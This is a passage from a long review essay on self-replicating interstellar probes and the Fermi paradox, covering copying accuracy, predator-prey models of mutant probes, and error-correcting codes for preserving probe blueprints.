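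The argument depends on how accurate the fastest factory is, which Kowald does not derive. Builders who don't need indefinite copying may well save time by giving it up, but only if it requires more accuracy than the fastest factory already has. If inaccurate work causes enough delay, the fastest factory may be accurate enough to keep its errors stable.

Kowald's own figures also show that decline hurts impatient builders, delaying probes by 1,600 years over the first 50 light years compared with a steady building time of 500 years. Builders who cared only about that distance would do better with a stable design as long as it added less than 160 years to each building period. For a target 100 light years away, the limit rises to almost 450 extra years per generation, nearly doubling the building time. For the first 25 light years it is only about 60, so the case for low accuracy is strongest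 for builders who want to expand very little.

As an explanation of the Fermi paradox, the argument has the same weakness as Sagan and Newman's, because it requires every civilisation to make the same choice. Kowald says that finite lives and resources are universal, which is plausible, but people with short lives sometimes start projects for distant descendants. Builders who wanted to claim the Galaxy would have good reason to devote resources to accurate copying.

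### Selection among unequal copies

All the probes of a generation are equally good in Kowald's model. In reality, some copies would be better than others, and the better ones would reproduce sooner. A lineage can keep its quality if each probe leaves, on average, more than one successor at least as good as itself. This is Eigen's condition, expressed as an absolute number of successors instead of an advantage over rivals.

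Suppose copies lose 5% of their quality on average, with results following a bell curve whose standard deviation is also 5%. About 16% of copies will match or surpass their parent. A lineage cannot sustain its quality if each probe leaves two successors, because usually neither matches the parent, but it can if each leaves seven. A lineage may therefore be unharmed by an average loss that would be fatal if its probes made fewer copies.

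At the leading edge, this conflicts with selection for speed. In Hanson's model, colonies at the front leave an average of one successor, so there are no extra successors to select among. For selection to make up for lost quality, the front would need about 6.3 arrivals per colony. In the worked example for that model, colonies would then have to stay 327 years at each star instead of 272, and the front would advance at 0.19c instead of 0.212c. A lineage that did not make up for lost quality would lead at first. But if its building time grew at the same rate as in Kowald's model, it would need more than 327 years at each star from the fifth generation on, and a lineage that maintained its quality would eventually overtake it.

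A factory could also test its copies before launch and recycle the bad ones. This avoids wasting flights on them, but it works only for flaws that the tests can find.

An experiment with mice shows how long such flaws can stay hidden. Sayaka Wakayama, Teruhiko Wakayama and colleagues cloned a mouse in 2005, then cloned the clone, and continued for 58 generations, publishing the results in Nature Communications in March 2026. The Natural Historian's *When Genomes Fail* reports that each generation added about 70 single-letter mutations, compared with 22 in mice that the team bred by mating siblings. Nevertheless, cloning became easier over the first 25 generations, and the team's 2013 report on that period, *Successful serial recloning in the mouse over multiple generations*, found no loss of efficiency.

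After that, large-scale damage to the chromosomes began to accumulate. By the 57th generation only 0.6% of cloning attempts succeeded, and according to TimesLIVE's *Mouse study shows repeated cloning causes grave genetic mutations* (2026), the 58th generation died within days of birth with no visible abnormality. Mice from the 50th generation still looked normal and lived as long as other clones, because the worst-damaged embryos never developed. Selection removed the fatal mutations in each generation, but the milder ones were passed on. Builders who tested a probe design for 25 generations could similarly miss errors that were building up in working probes.

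Nature Asia's *Limitations of repeated cloning in mice* (2026) notes that some animals and plants reproduce asexually without accumulating defects, so the mice do not show that every lineage of copies must fail. Cloning also starts from body cells, which collect more mutations than the cells that animals normally reproduce from. Because the damage was to the mice's DNA, the experiment is evidence about blueprints, not about the worn tools Kowald describes.

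### When accuracy saves time

Kowald assumes that, beyond a certain point, copying more accurately takes longer. Some of the enzymes that copy DNA proofread by cutting out symbols they have just added. Ravasio, Husain and colleagues found in *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order* (2024; published in Science in February 2026) that proofreading can speed up copying. Biologists had long assumed that it slows copying down, because it removes mostly wrong symbols but also some right ones.

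The reason is that mistakes cause delays. A wrong symbol sits badly in the growing strand, and adding the next one can take from ten to a million times longer. In UChicago News' *UChicago scientists clock a driving factor in the evolution of error correction*, Husain compares this to putting a wrong piece into a jigsaw puzzle, which makes it hard to place the next piece. The average time to copy a strand of L symbols is about

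L × (t + μτ),

where t is the time per symbol without such delays, μ is the error rate and τ is the length of a delay. More proofreading raises t but lowers μ.

As an invented example, suppose copying takes one second per symbol, one symbol in 100 is wrong and each error causes a delay of 1,000 seconds. The average, including delays, is 11 seconds per symbol. If proofreading adds a second per symbol but cuts errors to one in 10,000, the average falls to 2.1 seconds. Another second of checking that cut errors to one in a million would raise the average to just over 3 seconds, because there would be hardly any delays left to prevent.

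Ravasio and colleagues simulated the evolution of a copying enzyme, starting from a random set of chemical reactions and selecting only for speed. Proofreading evolved anyway, and the error rate fell. They also examined another team's measurements of 213 variants of a real enzyme. The more active variants tended to be more accurate, across error rates spanning a factor of 10,000. This is good evidence that speed and accuracy can go together, although the measure of activity combined an enzyme's speed with its ability to keep going without falling off the strand.

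Another of their simulations is closer to a factory. Cells divided as soon as they had assembled a structure of a certain size, even if its parts were in the wrong order. Selection for fast assembly still favoured cells that regularly took apart some of what they had built, because badly joined pieces were slow to build on. This made the finished structures more orderly.

These results fit the general shape of Kowald's curve, in which replication is slow at both very low and very high accuracy. They show that the accuracy at which replication is fastest depends on how much delay an error causes, and that it can be very high if the delays are long. In a factory, a part that does not fit could hold up an entire assembly line. Selection for speed would then favour lineages that check their work, even if their builders did not care about the distant future.

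Starting again does not always save time. Ravasio's team derived a rough rule for when to abandon slow attempts at a process that either goes well or gets stuck. Under this rule, if 5% of attempts get stuck, abandoning them saves time only when a stuck attempt takes more than 2.05 times as long as a normal one. In Kowald's model, a 5% loss of quality lengthens the next building period by only 6%, so scrapping an entire factory over it would waste time. Replacing a single bad part would take far less time and could still be worthwhile.

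Selection for speed corrects only the errors that cause delays. *When proofreading improves both speed and accuracy* (2026) treats proofreading as a race in which a wrong symbol stays in the strand if copying resumes before the enzyme has cut it out. The enzyme therefore has little time to remove an error that does not delay copying. In a probe's factory, a jammed conveyor would delay production and quickly be noticed, but a wrong instruction about what to do once the last free star is taken would not delay any copy.

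## Mutant probes that consume other probes

A probe needs refined metals, electronics and fuel to build its copies, and the most concentrated supply of these in a star system may be another probe. A lineage that began to dismantle its relatives would gain material and remove competitors. Researchers working on the Fermi paradox have asked whether such predators could halt the probes' expansion, and two papers have tested the idea with equations.

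### Why a probe is worth dismantling

Metal is plentiful in asteroids but takes a lot of work to extract, because a factory like Freitas's has to mine and refine rock before it can make any parts. A finished probe already contains pure metals, working components, and rare elements gathered from large amounts of rock. On Earth, recycling aluminium takes about 5% of the energy needed to make it from ore, and a probe that could reuse whole motors or computers might save even more. Forgan (2019) considered cannibalising other probes the most energy-efficient way to replicate in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*.

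Other probes would supply little material, however. Forgan's model allows at most 20,000 normal probes at a star. If each came with 450 tonnes of machinery, the weight of Freitas's factory, together they would contain 9 million tonnes of material. The Solar System's asteroid belt has more than 200 billion times as much. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, likewise expects a star system's resources to far exceed what a probe needs to replicate. Predation would therefore save time and energy rather than relieve a shortage of material, and a predator would have little reason to stop mining.

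Saving time is most valuable at the leading edge, where selection favors short stays in Hanson's model. But almost every star there is unoccupied, so a predator would find few probes to consume. It would do best in the settled region behind the edge.

### How relatives become prey

Builders would presumably program their probes to leave one another alone, which requires each probe to recognise its own kind. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, suggest that small copying errors would produce variants that other probes still accept. A larger error might leave a probe unable to recognise the original model as "self", and it would treat the originals as raw material. On this account, a probe could become a predator without gaining a new ability, because it already collects and processes metal and the mutation removes the exception that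 protected its relatives.

Something similar happens in *Pristionchus pacificus*, a roundworm about a millimetre long that eats the larvae of other worms. According to the Max Planck Society's *A peptide against cannibalism*, adults spared larvae of their own line but attacked those of other species and even of other lines within their own species. They always touched a larva with their nose before biting. The protection depends partly on SELF-1, a protein of 63 amino acids on the worm's surface, and changing a single amino acid in its variable region removed the protection. But when the researchers gave the protein to larvae of another species, the adults still attacked them, so the worms must also check for something else.

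Hiramatsu and Lightfoot later found that this system has backups, in *Kin-recognition and predation shape collective behaviors in the cannibalistic nematode Pristionchus pacificus* (2023). They studied a strain with two versions of the gene. Disabling one had no visible effect, disabling the other led adults to kill some of their kin, and disabling both led to more killing. Even then the defect was mild, and the worms still gathered in groups. In probes with several independent recognition signals, recognition might also fail gradually, with one mutation causing only occasional attacks.

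Recognition can fail in the individual being identified or in the one identifying it. SELF-1 marks a larva as kin, so a larva with a damaged version becomes prey. Likewise, a probe with a damaged marker would be at risk from its relatives. A probe that misread other probes' markers would become a predator, and if it rejected every marker, it would also eat its own copies. The most successful predator would spare its own kind but treat the original model as foreign. Chen and colleagues assume predators of this type, and they agree with Forgan that cannibalism among the predators would not change the overall conclusion.

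### Slowing an expansion

Chyba and Hand brought the idea of predatory probes into the Fermi debate in their 2005 review *Astrobiology*, crediting it to the biologist S. R. Palumbi. They criticised models of galactic colonisation for relying on exponential reproduction and neglecting ecology. They asked why self-replicating machines, if they could evolve, would not evolve to prey on one another. Under standard ecological equations, the resulting food chain would slow the population's growth and therefore its spread. They also warned against assuming that evolving machines would keep the behaviour their builders had intended.

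Chyba and Hand claimed only that predation would slow the expansion, and they doubted that anyone could confidently choose the numbers for such a model. Sagan and Newman had also imagined probes eating one another, but Ellery reports that in their scenario this happened only after 150 generations of unchecked growth had turned the Galaxy into some 10^47 probes. Predators that arose by mutation could appear while most of the Galaxy still had no probes.

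Wiley replied that predators would have trouble catching their prey. Unlike animals, which rest, feed and wander, probes leave home in all directions at top speed, and one probe can hardly intercept another between the stars. Predators also have to stop and build copies. If they arose to the east of the home system, they could not prevent the expansion from reaching the western edge of the Galaxy. At most they would leave a "predator shadow", an unexplored region beyond the place where they arose. Predators that arose at enough points around the home system could enclose the expansion, but probes from other civilisations might still fill the gaps.

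Wiley also considered predators that copy themselves less often and so spend less time at each star. They could overtake their prey, but only in one direction, so they could not thin out the whole expansion at once. Ready-made parts might let predators leave sooner without making fewer copies, but the chase would still be long. If all probes take 100 years to fly ten light years, and normal probes then build for 100 years and predators for 50, the expansion advances at 0.05c and the predators cross settled territory at 0.067c. Predators that arose at the eastern edge when the settled region was 2,000 light years across would reach the western front after 120,000 years. By then the front would have moved another 6,000 light years, a small part of the Galaxy's width.

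At the front of the expansion, predators would run out of prey and have to mine or wait for more probes to settle. They could follow the expansion closely without stopping it. Owen and Lewis, in *How predation can slow, stop or reverse a prey invasion*, studied a similar problem on Mount St. Helens, where insects have slowed the return of lupins. In models of this kind, specialised predators can reverse an invasion only if the prey decline when they are sparse, for example because they cannot find mates. A probe can reproduce alone, so predators would struggle to push the front back.

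Wiley conceded that in a finite galaxy, perfectly lethal predators would eventually wipe out defenceless prey, but asked why the prey should be defenceless. Nicholson and Forgan called Wiley's point about the chase obvious, but six years later Forgan, an astronomer at the University of St Andrews, returned to the question and modelled what happens once predators and prey share the same stars.

### Forgan's network of stars

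Forgan used the Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey. Leaving out travel between stars, they describe the number of normal probes R and predators P at one star:

dR/dt = b_R R(1 − R/K) − d_R R P

dP/dt = b_P R P − d_P P.

Normal probes multiply at a rate of b_R = 0.6, slowing as their number approaches the star's carrying capacity of K = 20. The model counts probes in thousands, so each star can support at most 20,000 normal probes. Predators remove normal probes at a rate set by d_R = 1.333. They multiply by consuming normal probes (b_P = 1) and die at a constant rate (d_P = 1), so they disappear if there is no prey.

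He placed 500 stars in the Galactic habitable zone, a ring where stars have enough heavy elements for rocky planets and are far from the regions where stellar explosions are most frequent. He linked them in a minimum spanning tree, which joins every star with the shortest total length of links. Both kinds of probe travel along these links to neighbouring stars.

When normal probes are common, predators multiply and eat most of them. The predators then starve, the normal probes recover and the cycle starts again. In a simulation with little movement of probes between stars, each cycle lasted about 9 million years, and the swings became smaller until the numbers settled after 200 to 400 million years.

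Ellery gives the period of predator-prey cycles as 2π√(τ_prey τ_pred), where each τ is the characteristic time of one population. If Forgan's rates are per million years, the period is 8.1 million years, and larger swings take somewhat longer. The carrying capacity damps the cycles, which would otherwise continue indefinitely. Near equilibrium, the swings shrink to 37% of their size every 67 million years, so about 5% of their original size is left after 200 million years.

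The final numbers follow from setting both rates of change to zero:

R* = d_P/b_P = 1

P* = b_R(1 − R*/K)/d_R = 0.43.

Each star ends up with about 1,000 normal probes and 430 predators. Predation has reduced the normal probes to 5% of capacity, but if flows between stars roughly cancel out, there are still about half a million of them across the network. Ellery puts the number of stars in the real habitable zone at about 12 billion, which would mean 12 trillion normal probes at 1,000 per star.

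The number of normal probes that survive depends only on how well the predators turn prey into copies and how quickly they die. The equations give these values for a single star when one parameter changes:

| Change | Normal probes | Predators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 430 |
| Normal probes multiply twice as fast | 1,000 | 855 |
| Carrying capacity is halved | 1,000 | 405 |
| Predators die twice as fast | 2,000 | 405 |
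| Predators gain 100 times as much from each kill | 10 | 450 |

Faster replication by the normal probes therefore only increases the number of predators. To reduce the normal probes to one per star, predators would have to gain 1,000 times as much from each kill as Forgan assumed, or live 1,000 times as long.

Forgan also found that the behaviour is sensitive to birth and death rates, the local carrying capacity and the flow between stars. In some solutions the populations oscillate, while in others they settle at fixed numbers both locally and across the network. Normal probes sometimes outnumber predators, and they can persist in large numbers in all these cases. He concluded that predation is "weak at best" as an answer to the Fermi paradox, because it would not remove enough probes to explain why we see none.

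### Predators that can also mine

Chen and colleagues agreed with this conclusion but thought the model had an important flaw. Forgan's predators starve without prey, as foxes would without rabbits. A mutant probe, however, would probably still be able to mine asteroids. They therefore gave the predators access to ordinary resources and allowed normal probes to keep mutating into predators. If x is the number of original probes and y the number of mutants, their equations are

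dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx.

The x originals multiply at rate α, and the y mutants eat them at a rate set by β. In each unit of time, a share B of the originals turns into mutants. The mutant population grows by δxy from eating originals and by Ay from mining, and mutants die at rate γ. The authors assume that A is greater than γ, so mutants can grow in number by mining alone. In their main example, α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, B = 0.01 and A = 0.95, with time in arbitrary units.

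Rearranging the equations shows what happens to each population:

dx/dt = x(α − B − βy)

dy/dt = y(A − γ + δx) + Bx.

The originals decline whenever the mutant population, y, is above (α − B)/β, which is 1.98 in the example. The mutants always grow at a rate of at least A − γ, or 0.75, however few originals are left, so y must pass 1.98 and keep rising. The originals then decline faster and faster until they die out. The two populations could balance only if the original population, x, were −7.1, which is impossible.

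The example starts with 300 originals and 300 mutants, so the mutants begin far above the threshold. Starting with a single mutant would delay the originals' decline by less than one time unit. The originals also die out without continual mutation (B = 0), as long as there is at least one mutant at the start.

After that, the mutants grow exponentially by mining. Chen and colleagues conclude that predation reduces the total number of probes even less than Forgan thought. They describe the mutants' growth as comparable to that of a fleet without mutations, but in their example the mutants grow at a rate of 0.75, while the originals alone grow at a rate of 1. So the originals would multiply faster than the mutants in empty territory. They could lose every settled system and still be ahead at the leading edge of the expansion until no empty stars were left.

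### A shutdown that might backfire

Builders could define "self" as a range of acceptable designs, but Chen and colleagues advise against adding a kill code that stops a new probe from gathering material if it mutates outside that range. They argue that the code would link a probe's ability to recognise its own kind with its ability to gather material. Cells have a similar safeguard. They can destroy themselves when they cannot repair their DNA, although this sometimes fails and can lead to cancer.

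If the systems for recognizing other probes and for mining are linked, a single mutation might affect both and produce a probe that cannot mine but still eats other probes (A = 0 in the equations). The mutants then depend on the originals, so the two populations either cycle or settle at fixed numbers, and exponential growth ends. If the systems are separate, a mutant that loses recognition will more likely keep its ability to mine. Such mutants will replace the originals, but the total number of probes will continue to grow.

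This advice suits builders who want as many probes as possible, whether originals or mutants. Builders who want their original design to survive should prefer predators that cannot mine. In one of the paper's examples, where such predators are also very prone to breakdown (γ = 5,000), the population settles at about 47,600 originals and two mutants. In the main example, where mutants can mine, no originals remain.

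The kill code would also stop many mutants before they consumed any probes, a benefit that the equations leave out. Chen and colleagues do not estimate how often it would fail in the way they fear. They support their concern by comparing probes to viruses, in which a mutation that helps the virus spread can also change how ill it makes people. The comparison shows that linked traits can change together, but not how likely this is in probes. Checking a probe's blueprint before it becomes active, as Wiley suggested, would not depend on recognising other probes.

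### What the models leave out

Neither paper derives its rates from the engineering of a probe. Chen and colleagues say the coefficients are unknown and that they are interested only in the general pattern. Forgan's 9-million-year cycles imply that normal probes take over a million years to double in number, even with plenty of room. If a probe made two copies every 200 years, as Barrow and Tipler's guesses would allow, the population could grow thousands of times faster. Speeding up all of Forgan's rates equally would not change the final numbers at each star, but it would shorten the cycles to a couple of thousand years. Flights between stars would then take up a substantial part of each cycle.

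Forgan also assumes that stars stay in fixed positions and that probes never run out of resources. His probe populations take roughly as long to reach equilibrium as the Sun takes to orbit the Galaxy, about 230 million years. In that time, stars drift apart and acquire new neighbours, so the network of stars would change before the populations stabilised.

The standard equations are also unreliable for very small populations, because they let a fraction of an individual survive and reproduce. Ecologists call this the "attofox" problem, after a model in which a tiny fraction of a fox could later repopulate an area. Chen and colleagues illustrate these equations with three predators and three prey at the start. If each unit stands for one probe, the prey fall to about half a probe and then recover. Real prey would sometimes die out at that point, although in Forgan's network, probes from a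 neighbouring star could replace them.

Chen and colleagues leave out a carrying capacity because they expect it to be very large, though they acknowledge that one would eventually level off the mutants' growth. Without it, even excellent defences only delay the originals' decline. If the originals became 1,000 times harder to kill, they would start to decline when there were 1,980 mutants instead of two, but mutants growing at a rate of 0.75 would reach that number only about nine time units later. If something else limited the mutants to 1,000, the originals could survive, provided that they still had material and room to grow.

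A shared limit on resources might not save the original probes. The mutants could fill the system themselves, leaving the originals to cope with both crowding and attacks. In ecology, prey that compete with their predators for the same food can generally survive only if they are better at exploiting it. The original probes might meet this condition if the mutation that turned the others into predators also damaged the mutants' mining equipment.

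The originals might also survive in a refuge that predators rarely reach. The second model cannot include one because it treats all probes as a single mixed population. In a real expansion, the leading edge could be a refuge, and so could isolated stars that predators had not found or had left after eating everything there.

Defences do not evolve in either model. Chen and colleagues mention that builders might program probes to evade or fight rivals, but they do not model this. Originals that hid, armed themselves or recognised predators from a distance would leave more descendants wherever predators were common, and the predators might then evolve better ways to catch them. Defences would use resources, so at the leading edge, where predators are rare, selection for speed would favour undefended lineages, which would be easy prey once predators arrived.

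Ellery expects error correction and a limit on the number of generations to prevent this kind of arms race. Ellery also argues that even if predators did evolve, populations would oscillate rather than go extinct. This is true of predators that depend entirely on their prey, but not of the original probes in Chen and colleagues' model, which Ellery cites to support the view that the Fermi paradox remains unsolved.

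### The same number of probes from a different lineage

Which probes survive matters a great deal to their builders but hardly matters for the Fermi paradox, because the absence of a trillion mutants from our sky would be as surprising as the absence of a trillion originals. One lineage could replace all the others over millions of years without changing the total number of probes in the galaxy.

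Chen and colleagues expect such replacements to happen repeatedly, since the mutants will eventually produce predators of their own. Each successful mutant might differ from the original probes in only a few instructions and could still explore and send reports home. But its descendants would also inherit any other changes already in its blueprint, including those unrelated to its success.

At the loss rate used above, about 5% of lineages would have lost the instructions for Shulman's postponed goals after 500 generations. If a predator then arose in a random lineage and its descendants replaced all the other lineages, there would be about a 5% chance that no probe in the Galaxy had those instructions.

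## Error correction for the blueprint

The 1 in 10,000 chance of losing an instruction in each generation was an invented figure, and engineers could make the real one much smaller. A blueprint is digital data, which engineers have been protecting from noise since the 1940s. They can store several copies, add codes that repair damage, test a blueprint before a new probe starts and repeat important calculations on separate hardware. These methods are so effective against random, independent errors that a galaxy full of probes might never let one through, but there are doubts about how well they would work against other kinds of errors.

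### Several copies and a vote

The simplest method is to store the blueprint several times and compare the copies regularly. If two of three copies have a 1 in some position and the third has a 0, the probe changes the 0 to a 1. This method fails only if the bit at the same position has flipped in most of the copies since the last comparison.

As an invented example, suppose the blueprint is 10^12 bits long, 10^11 probes carry it, and each stored bit has a 10^-9 chance of flipping between repairs. If each probe stores one copy, about 10^14 of the fleet's 10^23 bits flip, or 1,000 per probe. If each probe stores three copies and repairs them by majority vote, a bit ends up wrong only when at least two copies flip at the same position. Any of three pairs could flip, so the chance is about 3 × (10^-9)^2 per position, and the fleet ends up with about 300,000 wrong bits. With five copies, at least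 three must flip, which can happen in ten ways, and the expected number of wrong bits across the fleet is about 0.001.

These figures are for one interval between repairs. If all the probes repair their copies daily for two million years, or 10,000 generations of 200 years, the errors add up:

| Copies in each probe | Wrong bits in the fleet after one day | After two million years |
|---|---|---|
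| 1 | 10^14 | 4 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 730,000 |
| 7 | 4 × 10^-12 | 0.003 |

The repairs also have to continue in flight. A probe that carried three copies and repaired them daily for a century would arrive with an average of 0.1 wrong bits, compared with about 4,000 if it made no repairs on the way.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman asked whether institutions run by AI could keep their values unchanged for millions of years, and concluded that error correction could practically eliminate small hardware faults. In the paper's online discussion in December 2022, Finnveden supported this with a calculation for preserving a petabyte (8 × 10^15 bits) for a billion years, with daily voting among the copies. It used an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 flips per 100 billion bits per day. Three copies would still leave a million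 or more errors, but five would give a 99.99% chance of none. To survive accidents that destroy a whole computer, Finnveden would keep five copies at each of five sites, or 25 in total.

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), Ellery and the computer scientist A. E. Eiben also suggest five copies for a self-replicating machine on the Moon. They mention a natural precedent, the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans*, which survives extreme radiation with the help of four to ten copies of its genome.

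Memory that resists radiation can take up a lot of room. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), Ellery proposes magnetic core memory, which stores each bit in a small magnetised ring and was used on the Apollo spacecraft. By Ellery's figure for the 1960s, a cubic metre held about a million bits, so one copy of the example blueprint would fill a cube 100 metres on each side. A probe would need far denser memory and would have to make up for that memory's higher error rate.

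### Codes that take less storage

Voting repeats every bit, although hardly any of them flip. An error-correcting code needs less extra data because each check bit covers several data bits at once. The Hamming code, one of the simplest, adds three check bits to every four data bits. Each check bit covers a different combination of data bits, so if one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it. In the example, this code would leave about 500,000 damaged blocks in the fleet per day, which is not much worse than keeping three copies. It needs 75% extra storage instead of 200%.

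Better codes work on longer blocks. Ellery and Eiben point to the standard for spacecraft transmissions, which applies one code on top of another. One, a Reed-Solomon code, groups bits into eight-bit symbols and adds 32 check symbols to every 223 data symbols, which takes 14% more storage. It can repair up to 16 wrong symbols in a block, including a run of a hundred neighbouring damaged bits. For a block to fail in the example, at least 17 of its 255 symbols would have to go wrong on the same day, and the expected number of such failures in the fleet is about 10^-92. Even if no probe repaired anything for a century, the expected number would be only about 10^-14.

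In 1948, Claude Shannon worked out how much extra data reliable storage or transmission requires. Every noisy channel has a capacity, the maximum share of the transmitted bits that can carry useful data. Below that limit, suitable codes can make the chance of an error as small as the user likes. Greater reliability requires longer blocks but no larger share of extra data. If 1% of bits flip, the theoretical minimum is about 9% extra. If one in a billion flips, as in the example, the minimum is about 31,000 extra bits for the entire 10^12-bit blueprint.

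Shannon's theorem gives no method for constructing such codes, and long blocks take more work to decode. But as Finnveden and colleagues note, the best codes now come close to the limit. The problem is essentially solved for random flips in stored data.

### A check before the new probe starts

The checksum that Wiley suggested, a number computed from the blueprint, detects damage but does not repair it. Every probe carries the checksum of the original blueprint. Before a new probe starts work, it computes the checksum of its own blueprint and compares the two. If they differ, it can request another copy from its parent or stay switched off. Wiley calls a mutant caught this way a still-birth.

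With a well-designed 256-bit check, a random change passes with probability 2^-256, or about 10^-77. If all 10^11 probes received a damaged blueprint in each of 10,000 generations, the expected number of damaged blueprints to pass would be about 10^-62. A crude checksum, such as the sum of all the bits, would miss far more errors because two opposite flips cancel out.

The reference number must come from the original blueprint. If a factory computed a new number from its own damaged blueprint and gave both to its copies, every copy would pass the check despite the damage. The factory therefore has to give its copies the old number unchanged, and the probes need some protection for that number too.

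### Reliable computing with unreliable parts

The circuits that probes use to decode their blueprints, compare copies and control their factories sometimes fail, and a wrong result in the middle of a calculation can spoil everything that follows. In the 1950s von Neumann showed that unreliable parts can compute reliably if each one fails rarely enough. Finnveden and colleagues describe the simplest method, in which the machine splits the calculation into steps, carries out each step on several pieces of hardware, and uses the most common result as the input to the next.

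The device that counts the votes can fail too, and a result that passes through a single voter is no more reliable than that voter. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay on self-replicating machines, calls this an apparently infinite regress, since every checker needs another checker. Von Neumann avoided it by using many voters in parallel. A bundle of wires carries each value, and each voter compares three wires and sends its result along one wire of the next bundle.

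Suppose 1% of the wires carry a wrong value and each voter errs once in 1,000 times. A voter's output is wrong if it errs or if at least two of its inputs are wrong, so after one round about 0.13% of the wires are wrong. In later rounds the share stays close to 0.1%, so the majority in a bundle of 1,000 wires is practically always right. But if voters err more than one time in six, the share of wrong wires rises towards half, and the information is lost.

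The hardware that error correction needs for each step grows slowly with the length of the calculation. A calculation of w steps takes a number of operations proportional to w log w, so squaring the number of steps only doubles the hardware needed for each step. Finnveden and colleagues name two conditions: the machine must work with separate values such as 0 and 1, and errors must occur independently. Ellery and Eiben's Moon machine would only partly meet the first condition, because it stores its program digitally but computes with analogue circuits, whose values can drift by any small amount.

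### The case for near-perfect copying

Wiley cites both the reliability of computer memory and the files that computers copy and send around the world with almost no unnoticed errors. That accuracy depends on error correction. Without it, a blueprint of 10^12 bits in ordinary memory would change by about 15 bits a day at the error rate Finnveden used. The calculations above support Wiley if errors are corrected.

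Wiley also expects a probe to be at least as intelligent as a person and to have no trouble recognising a severely abnormal copy. But a parent probe could easily overlook a slight change to the instruction about what to do once the last free star is taken. A parent that had itself mutated might even reject its sound copies and approve the altered ones.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky approached the question from selection, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He was answering the claim that evolution continues wherever competitors with limited resources can pass on their characteristics. He objected that this says nothing about how strong the selection is, and turned to Price's equation:

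change in the average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic).

If the members of a population are almost identical, the covariance is close to zero and the average hardly changes. Yudkowsky concluded that complex adaptations need substantial variation, accurate inheritance and frequent replacement of much of the population, all sustained over many generations.

However, low variation may only delay selection. Suppose one mutant in a well-mixed fleet of 10^11 probes leaves 3% more successors than the others. By Yudkowsky's rule of thumb, its line has about a 6% chance of avoiding early extinction. If it does, its descendants will make up half the fleet after roughly 860 generations. Low variation prevents evolution only if no useful variant ever appears or there are too few generations for one to spread.

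Yudkowsky also assumed there would be few generations, since tiny machines that ate the Earth would soon run out of material. Probes that cross the Galaxy in short jumps would go through far more generations. By his figure, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. At that rate, thirteen such genes could spread one after another in 10,000 generations, but not even one could finish spreading in 500.

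A reader commented on the essay that some dangerous changes need no complex adaptation. If a separate circuit controls when a machine stops replicating, one mutation that breaks it could start runaway growth. The objection is sound, so builders have to prevent single harmful changes as well as long series of improvements.

### Designs in which every mutation is fatal

Yudkowsky took a possible solution from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Builders would encrypt the blueprint so that a single flipped bit scrambles the whole text when a machine decrypts it. Each machine would pass on the encrypted version. Almost any change to the stored text would then leave a probe with a blueprint it could not build from.

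Encryption has an advantage over a checksum because a probe that cannot decrypt its instructions has nothing to run on, while one that fails a checksum test can still run on a damaged blueprint. A lineage could escape this safeguard by storing the decrypted blueprint, passing it to its copies and making them read it directly, but that would probably take several changes at once.

Such a probe must repair its blueprint before decrypting it. With one copy and no repair, the 1,000 flips per interval in the example would kill almost every probe. With three copies, about one probe in 330,000 would have a wrong bit, a loss too small to threaten the fleet. Many common ciphers work on short blocks, so a flipped bit scrambles only a small part of the text. Builders would have to link the blocks so that damage to one corrupted all of them.

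Ellery and Eiben consider another way to make all mutations fatal, which is to write the blueprint in a brittle form. A change is more likely to ruin the machine if the blueprint describes every part directly than if it contains rules for growth. They compare the result to a mule, which lives but normally cannot reproduce. Brittleness is hard to prove by testing, though, because a blueprint of 10^12 bits has 10^12 possible single flips and about 5 × 10^23 possible pairs of flips, and engineers could try only a tiny fraction of them. Encryption does not depend on such trials, because it scrambles the text wherever the damage falls.

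### Slowed or stopped

In a 2025 paper, Ellery relied on layered codes and a generation limit to keep probes from diverging into predators and prey. Ellery expected the same measures to rule out an error catastrophe in the blueprint, and precise measurement and calibration to keep the built parts accurate. The paper cites earlier work by Ellery and Eiben in support.

Ellery and Eiben were less confident in the 2019 paper. They thought that divergence in a growing population appeared inevitable, and one interpretation they offered of their design was that it had slowed evolution, not halted it. Codes leave some errors uncorrected, so a mutation will eventually occur if the population keeps growing. They therefore planned additional safeguards, such as withholding materials that the Moon lacks, and did not allow their machine to learn, since codes cannot prevent changes that come from learning.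 In 2022 Ellery noted that controlling supplies would not work for interstellar probes. Among the 2019 safeguards, such probes would therefore depend much more heavily on error correction.

The disagreement is partly about numbers. Ellery and Eiben called an error rate of 10^-15 per bit desirable for a population of up to a million machines. In the example's fleet of 10^11 probes, that rate would produce 100 million wrong bits each time all the probes copied their blueprints, so it might only slow evolution without stopping it. The Reed-Solomon code would leave an expected 10^-92 failures per day, which is too few to matter in practice even over the perhaps trillions of years the galaxy will exist. If random flips were the only danger, Ellery's later confidence would be justified.

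Ellery and Eiben also discussed allowing some evolution while steering it. They doubted that steering could give full control, and warned that partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of safety. A very small calculated error rate could create the same illusion if the calculation left out the most likely failures.

### Damage that reaches every copy

The figures for voting come from multiplying small probabilities, which is valid only if the copies fail independently. Suppose one flip in a million has a cause that changes the same bit in every copy. The chance of a wrong bit is then at least 10^-15, no matter how many copies a probe carries. In the example, the fleet would get 100 million wrong bits a day instead of 0.001.

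A collision or a burst of radiation could damage all the copies in a probe at once, because they are at most a few metres apart. But it would usually damage each copy in a different place or make them all unreadable, so the probe would either detect the damage or fail. A mutation would result only if most copies changed in the same way and remained readable.

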